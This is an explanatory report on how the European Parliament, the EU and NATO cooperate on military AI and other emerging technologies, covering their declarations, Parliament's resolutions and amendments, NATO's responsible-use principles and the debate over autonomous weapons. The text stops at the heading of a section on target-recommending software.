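# The European Parliament and EU–NATO Cooperation on AI and Other New Military Technologies

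## How do the EU and NATO cooperate on new technology, and what is Parliament's role?

The European Union and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) are separate organisations that share most of their European members. NATO is a military alliance of 32 countries, which treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The EU has 27 member states, a common budget and the power to make law. Since the late 1990s it has built its own defence policy, the common security and defence policy (CSDP). Twenty-three countries belong to both organisations. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta belong only to the EU, and nine countries belong only to NATO, including the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway and Türkiye.

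Each of the 23 countries in both the EU and NATO has a single set of armed forces, which its government can assign to EU or NATO missions. Software or drones that a country develops with EU money therefore also have to work with NATO equipment. This overlap is the main practical reason the two organisations discuss technology. The European Parliament, the EU's directly elected assembly, has little direct part in these talks.

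### Emerging and disruptive technologies

The EU and NATO both use the label "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs) for new technologies that they expect to change warfare. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), the alliance's leaders began in December 2019 with seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. Defence ministers added new materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion, in February 2022. A year later they added next-generation communications networks and dropped data as a separate heading, because work on data had spread through NATO's other activities. The list now has nine areas. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command responsible for adapting the alliance's forces, puts AI, autonomy and quantum first in its published list.

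In February 2021, NATO's ministers endorsed an overall strategy for these technologies and gave two reasons for dealing with them. The first is that many are "dual-use", meaning that companies develop them for commercial markets and armed forces then have to find and adopt them. The second is that adversaries can do the same, so the strategy also covers protection against hostile use and against interference with the companies.

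The EU has a similar interest and more money. Clapp (2025), in *EU–NATO cooperation*, a briefing for Parliament's research service, lists AI, quantum, cyber and electronic warfare among the priorities of the European Commission's March 2025 white paper on defence. Clapp puts NATO's common funding at only about €4–5 billion a year, with no redistributive budget comparable to the EU's. To support innovation, NATO has the start-up accelerator DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund, while the EU has the European Defence Fund and the proposed AGILE programme.

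### Declarations, proposals and staff talks

EU–NATO cooperation is based on three political declarations, none of them a treaty. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission signed each one with NATO's Secretary General. Parliament's president did not sign any of them.

The EU and NATO's *Joint Declaration* of July 2016 chose seven fields for cooperation, including hybrid threats, cyber security, defence capabilities, and defence industry and research. Officials turned these fields into common proposals, and the governments on both sides endorsed 42 in December 2016 and another 32 in December 2017. The two organisations still report on these 74 proposals. The *Joint Declaration on EU-NATO Cooperation* (2018) added four priorities for faster progress: military mobility, counter-terrorism, resilience to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the women,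 peace and security agenda. It also welcomed the European Defence Fund as a contribution to European security. Neither declaration mentioned AI or emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs).

That changed with the third declaration, of 10 January 2023. In the text NATO published, the leaders promised to "expand and deepen" cooperation on newer subjects, including emerging and disruptive technologies, space, critical infrastructure and the security effects of climate change. Clapp quotes Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, who called the declaration a "highly important manifesto", and notes that others thought it largely symbolic. The sceptics have a point about technology, because the leaders attached no new set of proposals. The 74 existing proposals are older than NATO's first technology roadmap, and AI has entered the relationship mainly through meetings of officials.

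Those meetings take a few standard forms. A "Structured Dialogue" is a series of regular talks between the two staffs on one subject. There are now seven, on resilience, military mobility, climate, EDTs, space, cyber and the defence industry. In a "cross-briefing", an official from one organisation briefs a committee of the other. The two staffs counted more than 325 between the 2016 declaration and May 2025, and more than 340 by May 2026, which suggests roughly 15 in the latest year across all subjects.

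EU and NATO staff publish a joint progress report once a year. Because they are reporting on their own work and regularly find "substantial" progress, the reports are better evidence of which meetings took place than of what the meetings achieved.

The EU and NATO's *Tenth progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* covers June 2024 to May 2025. In that period, the two organisations briefed each other on AI and quantum technologies, among other subjects. At the second Structured Dialogue on emerging and disruptive technologies, in December 2024, officials discussed defence and dual-use applications of AI, quantum and biotechnology. They also compared their innovation programmes and discussed financing, testing, validation and standards. Separately, EU staff and NATO's research network, the Science and Technology Organization, discussed AI "and its responsible use".

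The EU and NATO's *Eleventh progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2026) covers June 2025 to May 2026. The Council of the EU, where member governments sit, took note of it on 18 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU and NATO continue to make progress in their partnership* (2026). AI is somewhat more prominent in it than in the tenth report. The Structured Dialogue on EDTs concentrated on AI, quantum technologies and innovation work with Ukraine. Officials also held staff talks on AI alone, a format absent from the tenth report. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments develop military capabilities together, discussed the "ethical development and deployment of AI" with NATO's research organisation.

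Neither report describes a joint AI project, a shared rule for using AI, or any conclusion that officials reached about it. The staffs describe their aim as mutual awareness and the exchange of practices. Judging by the published evidence, cooperation on AI has gone little further.

EU–NATO cooperation has come closest to a finished product on autonomous systems, for which the European Defence Agency and NATO staff worked out a common vocabulary and classification. This became a NATO standardisation recommendation, STANREC 4887, covering 36 nations. Shared terms are a modest but useful result, because two armies cannot agree on limits for an "autonomous" weapon if they mean different things by the word.

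### The dispute between Cyprus and Türkiye

Thirty-six is also the total number of countries in the EU, NATO or both, so the figure appears to include Cyprus and Türkiye. In more formal settings, those two countries are the main obstacle to cooperation. Cyprus belongs only to the EU, while Türkiye belongs only to NATO and does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus. Both organisations need the consent of all their members for formal dealings of this kind, so a dispute between Cyprus and Türkiye can block cooperation for the other 34 countries as well.

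As a result, Clapp writes, Türkiye blocks formal cooperation with the EU, and the EU and NATO have no formal framework for sharing intelligence or coordinating command structures. Specialists call this the "participation problem". In *The third EU-NATO joint declaration (10 January 2023)*, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) found that the problem had impaired cooperation in "countless" ways, including the transmission of documents to NATO.

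The effect is visible in meetings between the EU's Political and Security Committee and NATO's North Atlantic Council, where member states' ambassadors handle security policy. The two bodies met three times in the eleventh reporting period. The one formal session was about Operation Althea, the EU's military mission in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Althea runs under "Berlin Plus", a 2003 arrangement that lets the EU use NATO assets. The meetings on military mobility and on Ukraine were informal. Before May 2025, the ambassadors had not met in this format since 2022.

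Officials have found ways around the problem. NATO's capability targets, which set out what forces each ally should provide, are classified, but some allies invite EU staff to sit in on their planning consultations with NATO. The European Defence Fund's annual calls for proposals refer companies to NATO standards where these are unclassified. The two organisations also run "parallel and coordinated" crisis exercises. Such methods suit discussions of AI principles or investment, but they seem much less suited to work that depends on sensitive material, such as test results for a targeting system or intelligence about an adversary's AI. For that work, staff talks seem unlikely to replace a formal channel.

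The EU's pursuit of "strategic autonomy", the ability to act in defence without depending on others, has also caused friction. Some allies, notably the United States and eastern European countries, have seen it as a threat to NATO's central place. *Between the Berlaymont and the Glass Palace* (2026), from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, also points to tension between EU and NATO staff. The heads of the two military staffs still met on 20 November 2026 for their 26th conference, which focused on mobility and capability development, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and NATO deepen military ties, citing urgency in security landscape* (2026).

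### What Parliament can and cannot do

Parliament has no power over NATO. It cannot summon NATO's officials, amend its AI strategy or vote on its budget. The EU's member governments, the Commission and the High Representative (the EU's foreign policy chief) conduct EU–NATO cooperation, and Parliament does not decide on it.

Parliament has a right to be heard on the EU's own foreign and defence policy. Under the EU treaties, it may put questions and make recommendations to the Council and the High Representative, and it debates the policy twice a year. Its committees hold hearings and invite ministers, officials and experts. It also adopts own-initiative resolutions, which set out its views without a legislative proposal. These include an annual report on the CSDP and a 2021 resolution on EU–NATO cooperation. The resolutions are not binding, but governments and the Commission sometimes take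 up their ideas.

Parliament's position is far stronger when the EU spends money. It shares power with the Council over the EU's annual budget and over laws that set up programmes such as the European Defence Fund, so it can insist on conditions that companies must meet to receive EU funding for military AI. In April 2025, for example, Parliament adopted its position on the European Defence Industry Programme, a new scheme to support arms production, and agreed to begin negotiations with the Council, which had not yet settled its own position.

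Parliament's power over defence funding has large gaps. In May 2025 the Council adopted Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers up to €150 billion in loans for defence investment, under an emergency provision of the treaties that gives Parliament no vote. The European Peace Facility, a €17 billion fund that has paid for weapons for Ukraine, is outside the EU budget, so Parliament has no budgetary control over it.

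### From subcommittee to full committee

The Committee on Security and Defence (SEDE) does most of Parliament's work on defence. Until early 2025 it was a subcommittee of the Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET), so it prepared work for AFET, which adopted the reports that went to the full Parliament. As a full committee, SEDE now adopts its own reports.

The political groups had argued over an upgrade since the 2024 elections. Euronews (2024) reported that the socialist member López thought it would provide a direct line to a future defence commissioner and more institutional oversight. The Left group rejected the idea outright. Parliament approved the change on 18 December 2024 by 448 votes to 161, with 40 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendment of Annex VI*. The same decision created a committee on public health, so the vote does not measure support for a defence committee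 alone.

The European Parliament's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024) gave SEDE 43 members and a long list of responsibilities. Several bear directly on military AI and NATO:

- defence-specific research, development and innovation;
- programmes to strengthen Europe's defence industry, where the cooperation is for exclusively military use;
- oversight of the European Defence Agency;
- relations with security and defence partners, NATO included;
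- political oversight of Parliament's delegation to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly.

The words "exclusively military use" matter for AI because so much of the technology is dual-use. The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) could also claim a programme that funds both civilian and military AI. Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2025) reported that SEDE elected the German liberal Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann as its chair at its first meeting as a full committee in late January 2025, while members were still arguing behind the scenes with AFET and ITRE over who would handle what.

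### The delegation to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly

Parliament has one formal, indirect link to NATO, its delegation for relations with the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (DNAT). The Assembly brings together legislators from NATO and partner countries. It is separate from NATO and can only make recommendations to it, so DNAT can at best influence those recommendations.

DNAT has ten members, all from SEDE. The European Parliament's *Delegation for relations with the NATO Parliamentary Assembly* sets out its rights, which date from a 2005 decision by the Assembly's Standing Committee. The delegation ranks above an observer and below an associate member, a category for legislators from partner countries. Its members have full speaking rights in the Assembly's sessions but cannot vote. They may present their own texts, such as resolutions, recommendations or opinions, as well as a draft report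 if an Assembly committee invites them to. They may not table amendments to anyone else's text.

By Parliament's own account, the delegation has never used its rights to present texts and draft reports. Since setting up the delegation, Parliament has sought a better status for it, above all the right to table amendments. This priority is understandable, because amending a text that is already heading for a vote is much easier than winning support for a new one. Still, the delegation could already present a draft if it wanted the Assembly to take a position on EU–NATO cooperation in AI.

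There is no sign that the campaign has succeeded. Clapp described the same rights in July 2025, and the delegation had announced no change by the end of the Berlin session in November 2026. However, Parliament's description of the delegation is partly out of date, since it still called SEDE a subcommittee in spring 2026.

The table lists other activities of the delegation and SEDE. It draws on the European Parliament's public record and adds a June 2026 meeting that NATO (2026) reported. For the Vilnius session, it gives the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's dates, which start a day earlier than Parliament's.

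| Date | Event | Subject on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 July 2025 | 107th Rose-Roth seminar, an Assembly event at the European Parliament | EU–NATO cooperation, democratic resilience, Ukraine |
| 10–13 October 2025 | Assembly's annual session, Ljubljana | No subject in the entry |
| 26 January 2026 | NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte with SEDE, AFET and DNAT | General exchange of views |
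| 29 May–1 June 2026 | Assembly's spring session, Vilnius | No subject in the entry; DNAT reported back to SEDE on 4 June |
| 10 June 2026 | Rutte with the leaders of Parliament's political groups | Importance of NATO–EU cooperation |
| 23 June 2026 | Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's Military Committee, with SEDE and DNAT | May meeting of NATO's chiefs of defence |
| 8 July 2026 | Assembly Secretary General Benedetta Berti and Italian senator Simona Malpezzi with DNAT | Parliamentary cooperation before NATO's Ankara summit |
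| 15 July 2026 | NATO Deputy Secretary General Radmila Shekerinska with SEDE and DNAT | Results of the Ankara summit |
| 20–23 November 2026 | Assembly's annual session, Berlin | Diplomacy, military capabilities, Ukraine |

None of these entries mentions AI, but most are only a sentence or two long, so they are weak evidence of what people discussed. For instance, NATO (2026) reports that Shekerinska answered members' questions on 15 July but does not list the questions. New technology may well have come up, because the summit she came to explain had approved a package to help technology companies expand production and a counter-drone initiative worth over $40 billion. The entries do show that neither Parliament nor NATO presented AI as the subject of any of these meetings.

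The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's Resolution 495 (2024) concerns the responsible military use of AI. Under the 2005 rules, the European Parliament's delegates could speak in the debate but could not vote on the resolution or propose changes to it. They will have a chance to make their case at the European Parliament in spring 2027, when the Assembly is due to meet there.

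## What has Parliament asked the EU and NATO to do together on AI?

In July 2021 the European Parliament called on the EU and NATO to fund AI research together. Two resolutions on defence cooperation from early 2026 contain no such request. One lists AI among the capabilities that the EU and its member states should develop, and the other does not mention AI. In both, Parliament still wanted close cooperation with NATO, but on matters such as troop movements, equipment standards and intelligence.

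A rapporteur drafts each of these non-binding resolutions and negotiates the wording with "shadow rapporteurs" from the other political groups. A committee then amends the draft and sends it to the full Parliament. The amendments can be more informative than the final text because they show what individual MEPs wanted before the groups compromised.

### The 2021 resolution

Antonio López-Istúriz White, a Spanish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted the 2021 report for AFET. The European Parliament's *EU-NATO cooperation in the context of transatlantic relations*, an official summary of the committee's version, says the committee wanted the two organisations to work harder together to lead the world in military technology, partly through "collaborative funding" of research into AI, quantum computing and other advanced technologies. The committee also listed AI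 as a subject for transatlantic cooperation and proposed a joint EU–NATO working group on cyber security.

Shared funding would have gone well beyond the staff talks the EU and NATO hold today, because they would have had to agree on a budget, which companies could apply and who would own the results. The summary does not specify an amount, programme or deadline.

The full Parliament adopted the report on 7 July 2021 by 493 votes to 90, with 103 abstentions, according to European Interest's *The EU and NATO should build a deeper partnership, say MEPs*. NATO adopted its AI strategy three months later, so MEPs had no NATO principles on military AI to endorse or criticise. Their request was about research money and competition with rivals.

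NATO's Deputy Secretary General, Mircea Geoană, applauded the draft report in a June 2021 debate with MEPs that NATO published, and expected it to "add an important perspective". His praise was a courtesy to Parliament and is weak evidence that NATO agreed to fund research jointly.

### The amendments

MEPs tabled 475 amendments in committee, according to Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records. The request for joint AI funding seems to have come from amendment 299, which the Dutch liberal Bart Groothuis signed. Its text, listed in Parltrack's *35 Amendments of Bart GROOTHUIS related to 2020/2257(INI)* (2021), has almost the same wording as the official summary. Groothuis also wanted the research to offer a democratic alternative to China's development of advanced military capabilities. The summary does not include that aim for the research, but it does call for a coordinated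 transatlantic strategy on China's military and technological rise.

The table compares a selection of the amendments on technology with the official summary. Groothuis signed the first three.

| Amendment | Proposal | Counterpart in the official summary |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | Transatlantic cooperation on emerging technologies and AI | Yes |
| 291 | A joint hub for information on cyber threats, and a joint cyber task force | In part: a joint working group on cyber security |
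| 299 | Joint EU–NATO funding of AI and quantum research | Yes |
| 349 | Autonomous software for maintenance, logistics and the targeting of weapons | None |
| 352 | Common EU AI capabilities, so that countries with little technical expertise do not fall behind | None |
| 355 | Cooperation between the European Defence Fund and NATO, and a "transatlantic DARPA" | None |
| 369 | A group of small companies to advise NATO's industry body, with the aim of an AI research agenda for the Alliance | None |
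| 427 | EU–NATO flagship projects, for example in emerging and disruptive technologies | None |
| 431 | AI to help move troops and equipment across Europe | None |

The summary is short, so the full report may have kept a proposal that the summary omits. But a new transatlantic research agency would have been one of the report's most striking demands, so the summary would probably have mentioned it. The committee probably kept the general request for shared funding and dropped most of the specific ideas for using it.

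The "transatlantic DARPA" is named after the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays for risky research that may be useful to armed forces years later. Amendment 355 combined the proposal for this agency with a wider plan for an open transatlantic defence market. The European Defence Fund would work with NATO to remove "barriers and protectionism", and member states would align their export licensing. A task force from the European Defence Agency and two NATO agencies would identify the best equipment to buy. The amendment did not specify who would fund or control the new agency.

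Amendment 349 went furthest on the use of force. Its supporters wanted EU and NATO planners to use autonomous software for targeting in both offensive and defensive systems, which is hard to reconcile with Parliament's more cautious resolutions on autonomous weapons.

### Two resolutions on allies and technology

In October 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on relations with the United States by 550 votes to 83, with 55 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's summary, *The future of EU-US relations* (2021), MEPs wanted the EU to seek "partnership in leadership" with the United States and also to develop its own strategic autonomy in defence and economic relations.

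Parliament returned to defence technology on 9 May 2023, with a resolution drafted by the Estonian EPP member Riho Terras. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for a coordinated EU-wide strategic approach to critical technologies* reported that MEPs adopted it by 520 votes to 76, with 31 abstentions. They backed a single EU approach to technologies critical to security and defence. Parliament's summary adds that they asked the Commission and member states to consider a European mechanism for pooling national research money. They also wanted EU spending on disruptive defence technologies to lead to equipment that works together and is bought jointly by member states.

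The committee's version of the Terras report (European Parliament, 2023) describes cooperation with partners outside the EU, "especially NATO allies", as key. That phrase refers to allied countries, not to a programme run with NATO itself. The pooling MEPs had in mind in 2023 was among Europeans.

### AI in the January 2026 resolution

On 21 January 2026 Parliament adopted its annual report on the CSDP, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026), which the Dutch social democrat Thijs Reuten drafted for SEDE. The report mentions AI in one of its 88 paragraphs and one of its recitals, and both mentions repeat the priorities of the Commission's March 2025 white paper on defence. MEPs considered it critical to develop AI along with air defence, ammunition, drones, quantum technology and several other capabilities, and called for joint efforts "by the EU and its Member States"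 to fill the gaps.

In the same paragraph, Parliament asks for standardisation in line with NATO standards. That would affect AI systems too, but it is much more limited than shared research. The resolution contains no request for the EU and NATO to work on AI together.

MEPs called for a European research agency, a "European DARPA", with "sufficient funding". They also supported a European Defence Innovation Network under the European Defence Agency to connect research institutes and companies with military users. The European DARPA would be part of a wider effort to boost defence and dual-use innovation, with money from windfall profits and "clawback funds". MEPs did not name a sum, and the paragraph containing these proposals mentions neither AI nor NATO.

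Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament asked the EU and NATO to streamline their planning of military capabilities, share more intelligence and cooperate on command-and-control systems, which commanders use to direct their forces. It also wanted member states, EU institutions and NATO to coordinate better in detecting and stopping hostile drones. Several of these requests could lead to joint work on AI, especially those on command systems and drones, but MEPs did not link them to AI.

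### The February 2026 resolution on partnerships

Three weeks later, on 11 February 2026, Parliament adopted a resolution on the EU's defence partnerships. The Polish EPP member Michał Szczerba was the rapporteur, and SEDE had approved the report by 26 votes to 6, with one abstention, according to European Interest's *MEPs call for security and defence partnerships*.

The European Parliament's *EU strategic defence and security partnerships* (2026) has a chapter on NATO. It lists many fields for EU–NATO cooperation, including military mobility, maritime security, cyber, space, energy grids and the defence industry, and describes common standards as a "crucial pillar" of the relationship. MEPs also proposed regular meetings of EU and NATO ministers and joint "strategic foresight exercises", in which officials would study future threats together.

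The resolution does not mention AI. It uses the phrase "disruptive technologies" once, outside the NATO chapter. In that passage, MEPs asked that the European Defence Agency's arrangements with foreign partners help protect such technologies, out of concern about losing them to outsiders.

MEPs supported AI cooperation indirectly. They called for the EU–NATO joint declarations to be fully implemented, which would include the 2023 promise on emerging and disruptive technologies. They also welcomed the EU and NATO staffs' structured dialogues, one of which covers these technologies. Some MEPs may have thought that officials were already dealing with the subject.

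The resolution also mentions Parliament's "enhanced partnership status" in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly but lists no new rights. Parliament sent the January resolution to NATO's Secretary General and the Assembly's president. It sent the February resolution only to the Council and the Commission, even though that resolution has a chapter on NATO.

Parliament's more specialised reports also start from European programmes. The European Parliament (2026) resolution on drones, for which the Latvian conservative Reinis Pozņaks was rapporteur, cites the Commission's white paper among its starting points. According to the press release *MEPs set out guidance for flagship European defence projects of common interest*, MEPs want clearer objectives, timelines and financing for the EU's large "flagship" defence projects, the subject of a report by the Italian social democrat Lucia Annunziata. They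 presented the flagships, which include the European Drone Defence Initiative, as a way to align national efforts with EU and NATO priorities. In this model, NATO helps to set the priorities for projects that the EU and its member states organise.

### From joint research to self-reliance?

The proposal for a transatlantic DARPA was a committee amendment that probably failed, while Parliament adopted the proposal for a European one. Comparing the two is therefore only weak evidence that the transatlantic idea became the European one.

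The adopted requests are a fairer comparison, and they differ. In 2021 MEPs wanted the EU and NATO to share the cost of AI research. In January 2026 they treated AI as a gap for the EU and its member states to fill. This is partly because the January text is an annual report on the EU's own defence policy, which naturally concentrates on the EU. The February resolution also leaves AI out, but its subject does not explain the omission.

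According to the European Parliament summary, the 2021 report already supported strategic autonomy, or European self-reliance, and presented it as complementary to NATO. MEPs' view of the United States changed more. In 2021 they welcomed the Biden administration's commitment to work with the EU and NATO. In January 2026 the European Parliament expressed "dismay" at the new US National Security Strategy, condemned US threats against Greenland, and called for contingency plans in case American troops left Europe quickly.

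Parliament has therefore become more wary of depending on the United States, and its requests on defence research now focus more on Europe. There is much less evidence that it has turned away from NATO itself, because in both 2026 resolutions it asks for more EU–NATO cooperation in other fields.

### The argument over strategic autonomy

The committee accepted the substance of Groothuis's proposal on AI research but kept the term "strategic autonomy" in the 2021 report. An amendment he signed would have replaced the term with phrases such as "increased European military coherence", while keeping the assurance that Europe did not want to weaken NATO.

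The Polish conservative Witold Waszczykowski later tried something similar in a text on EU–US relations. Parltrack's *615 Amendments of Witold Jan WASZCZYKOWSKI* lists his proposal to replace "open strategic autonomy" with "operational capability". He also wanted American and European technology companies to cooperate more on developing and applying AI.

MEPs who put NATO first do not necessarily want Europe to do less. Waszczykowski proposed that EU countries provide at least half of the capabilities needed to deter an attack on the continent. MEPs disagree mainly about whom Europe should develop its technology with. Another amendment, which Parltrack lists under Groothuis's name, bases the case for working with NATO on common technological standards and joint investment, which would keep both organisations militarily competitive. European forces also expect to fight alongside the other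 allies, so separate AI systems could cost more and work less well together.

Supporters of autonomy reply that this assumes a reliable United States. In the January 2026 resolution, the European Parliament warned of the "growing unpredictability" of US foreign policy and described dependence on external data and critical technologies as a weakness that others could exploit "for coercive purposes". This argument seems to apply more strongly to AI than to most military equipment. An army can keep firing a howitzer for some time after a dispute with the supplier, but it could lose access to a foreign company's AI model or cloud service almost at once.

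Those who put NATO first can answer that Europe has a poor record of working together. In the same resolution, MEPs noted that member states had still not met joint procurement targets set in 2007 and continued to favour their own industries. A European DARPA would depend on the same governments. MEPs also worried about duplication and wanted any new EU military headquarters to avoid copying NATO's.

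Parliament has tried to accommodate both sides, sometimes within one paragraph. In January 2026 it called on European allies to build a strong "European pillar" of NATO, but complained that the term "lacks definition" and hides member states' failure to carry out the EU's own defence policy. It added that the EU must be ready to act alone, in particular in the unlikely event that NATO could not reach a decision.

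Parltrack's *21 Amendments of Nathalie LOISEAU related to 2020/2257(INI)* includes another approach, a 2021 proposal to decide which of the two organisations should lead in each field. For AI, this might mean that the EU would fund research and NATO would set technical standards. Neither of the early 2026 resolutions assigns AI to either organisation.

### The objections of the critics

Ninety MEPs voted against the 2021 resolution and 103 abstained. The vote count does not show why, but amendments by three shadow rapporteurs give some idea of the objections, which had little in common.

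Jérôme Rivière, of the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, objected on grounds of sovereignty. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Jérôme RIVIÈRE related to 2020/2257(INI)* (2021), he considered relying essentially on EU–NATO cooperation "a major obstacle" to member states' own defence projects. Supporters could reply that the adopted resolution, published in the Official Journal's Polish edition as *Współpraca między UE a NATO w kontekście stosunków transatlantyckich* (European Parliament, 2021), requires cooperation to respect both organisations' decision-making autonomy and the particular character of each member state's defence policy. This protects a government's legal freedom to act independently, but Rivière's political concern remains because a shared AI programme would still compete with national projects for money and engineers.

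By contrast, the Irish left-wing member Mick Wallace proposed citing United Nations texts on non-intervention and colonial independence, as well as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2257(INI)*. The resolution partly addresses the concerns of neutral countries such as Ireland by recalling that EU–NATO cooperation must not prejudice the defence policy of EU members outside NATO. But MEPs also called the alliance a symbol of shared democratic values, which is unlikely to persuade anyone who objects to its military interventions.

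Mounir Satouri, of the Greens, proposed an amendment calling on the EU and NATO to clarify their future tasks through open public debate and discussion in national parliaments and the European Parliament (Parltrack, 2021). This concern for democratic control has since become more mainstream. In February 2026 the European Parliament described democratic accountability and parliamentary oversight as essential to EU–NATO cooperation.

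## Do Parliament and NATO want the same rules for military AI?

NATO and the European Parliament largely agree on how armed forces should build, test and supervise AI. They disagree mainly about weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Parliament wants an international ban on these weapons, while NATO's principles do not rule out any type of system. The two institutions also differ on who should check that armed forces follow the rules.

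### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021. The full text was not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted, but NATO released a summary. It lists four aims: to encourage responsible use of AI, speed up its adoption, protect allied technology and guard against hostile uses.

The summary also contains six Principles of Responsible Use. They apply to every kind of AI that NATO and its members develop or consider deploying:

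- Lawfulness means that AI must comply with national and international law. This includes human rights law and international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict.
- Responsibility and accountability require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A human must clearly be responsible, so that someone answers for a mistake.
- Explainability and traceability mean that people can understand a system well enough for their purposes and review its sources and methods. NATO or national authorities should also be able to verify how it works.
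- Reliability requires well-defined uses for each system, and tests of its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life. Software that recognises tanks in a desert would presumably need new tests before an army relied on it in a snowy forest.
- Governability means that people can detect unintended consequences and can disengage a system or switch it off if it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation requires active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI systems and their data, including bias related to gender or ethnicity.

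These principles are political commitments. NATO calls them a "baseline" for its members and states that they do not replace existing obligations. A country can keep its own stricter rules, and the summary sets no penalty for one that falls short. Terms such as "appropriate" also leave a lot to each government's judgement. This flexibility probably helped the allies agree, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

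### How NATO applies the principles

NATO released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, during its Washington summit. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), the revision made generative AI a top priority, but the official summary had few details. Generative AI produces text, images, computer code and other content. NATO considered it vital to use such technologies "as soon as possible" where applicable.

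The revision kept the six principles and focused on putting them into practice, with plans for an alliance-wide testing system that would use DIANA's test centres. Allies also wanted measurable steps on AI in NATO's defence planning. They identified problems the 2021 summary had not covered, such as accountability when people and machines work as a team, and the difficulty of adapting civilian software for military use. NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists no later AI strategy.

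The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which defence ministers approved in October 2022, is responsible for putting the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one expert, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO (2022), the board produces practical guides and is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard is a "process standard", so it concerns how an organisation develops and manages AI.

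The board's guidance has more force inside NATO than in member countries. The people in charge of AI projects in NATO's own bodies and commands periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Once the board issues the certification standard, these bodies will have to comply with it. National governments can choose whether to use the same material.

This supervision is fairly light because project leaders assess their own work. NATO also told the board not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly. That is a reasonable concern for an alliance worried about falling behind, but the instruction could make the board reluctant to delay a useful system.

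The certification standard may also be late. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the deadline. NATO's list of milestones, which runs to July 2026, includes the start of this work but not its completion. The list is selective, so the omission is only weak evidence that the standard is unfinished.

### Parliament's demand for human control

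Parliament began its work on military AI rules with a resolution on lethal autonomous weapon systems, adopted on 12 September 2018 by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) defines these as weapons without "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets. Six political groups, from the left to the Eurosceptic right, tabled the text together.

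MEPs asked EU governments to adopt a common position guaranteeing such control, "including during deployment" (resolution quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). They also called for international negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. MEPs noted that EU forces operated no weapons of this kind, so the ban would not have required them to give up existing equipment.

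On 20 January 2021 Parliament adopted a broader resolution on AI and international law, drafted by the French nationalist Gilles Lebreton. Parliament's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*, gives the vote as 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions. The majority was much narrower than in 2018, but this does not show that support for a weapons ban had fallen, because the resolution also covered courts, health care and facial recognition.

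MEPs wanted military AI to be "accountable, fair, traceable, reliable and governable", a list very close to the one NATO adopted nine months later. Both lists resemble the principles the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. Parliament also wanted a person to be able to correct, halt or disable any military AI system at any time, which is similar to NATO's principle of governability.

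The European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021), the Bulgarian edition of the full resolution, contains several stricter demands:

- A human must always decide whether the expected harm from an attack is proportionate to its military purpose.
- An independent body should regularly audit high-risk AI that armed forces use.
- States, whether or not they belong to NATO, should set out detailed procedures for authorising the use of lethal autonomous weapons. They should show these procedures to the public, or at least to their national parliaments.

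The last demand is inconsistently drafted. MEPs defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems without meaningful human control and called for a ban on them, but they also wrote that states could lawfully use such weapons as a last resort, under strict human control. By Parliament's own definition, a weapon under that much control would not be a lethal autonomous weapon. MEPs probably meant to ban systems that no human supervises and to restrict other highly autonomous weapons, but a treaty would need to make that distinction much more clearly.

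Parliament returned to the subject in a wide-ranging 2022 report on AI. In the committee's version, MEPs acknowledged that AI could improve the accuracy of targeting and reduce harm to civilians, but they also feared that it would make governments more willing to use force, and they repeated the call for a ban (European Parliament, 2022). SEDE and Parliament's human rights subcommittee discussed human control again at a workshop in July 2026.

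### Why the EU's AI Act does not settle the matter

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is legally binding, but it excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same software to hospitals and armies must follow the Act only for the civilian version.

François Arbault, a European Commission official responsible for the defence industry, told MEPs at a hearing in March 2021, before the Commission proposed the Act, that the legal basis did not allow the proposal to cover military uses, according to the European Parliament's *The External Policy Dimensions of AI* (2021). The Act relies mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, while member governments keep most of the power over defence. Parliament and the Council later adopted the Act with the military exclusion in place.

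As a result, neither the EU nor NATO has binding rules written specifically for how armed forces use AI. Countries must still obey international humanitarian law, which applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare. The EU also has one narrow but binding funding rule, which bars the European Defence Fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack targets. In its January 2021 resolution, the European Parliament welcomed its agreement with the Council on this exclusion. The exclusion does not stop a government from developing such a weapon with its own money.

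### An example: software that recommends targets

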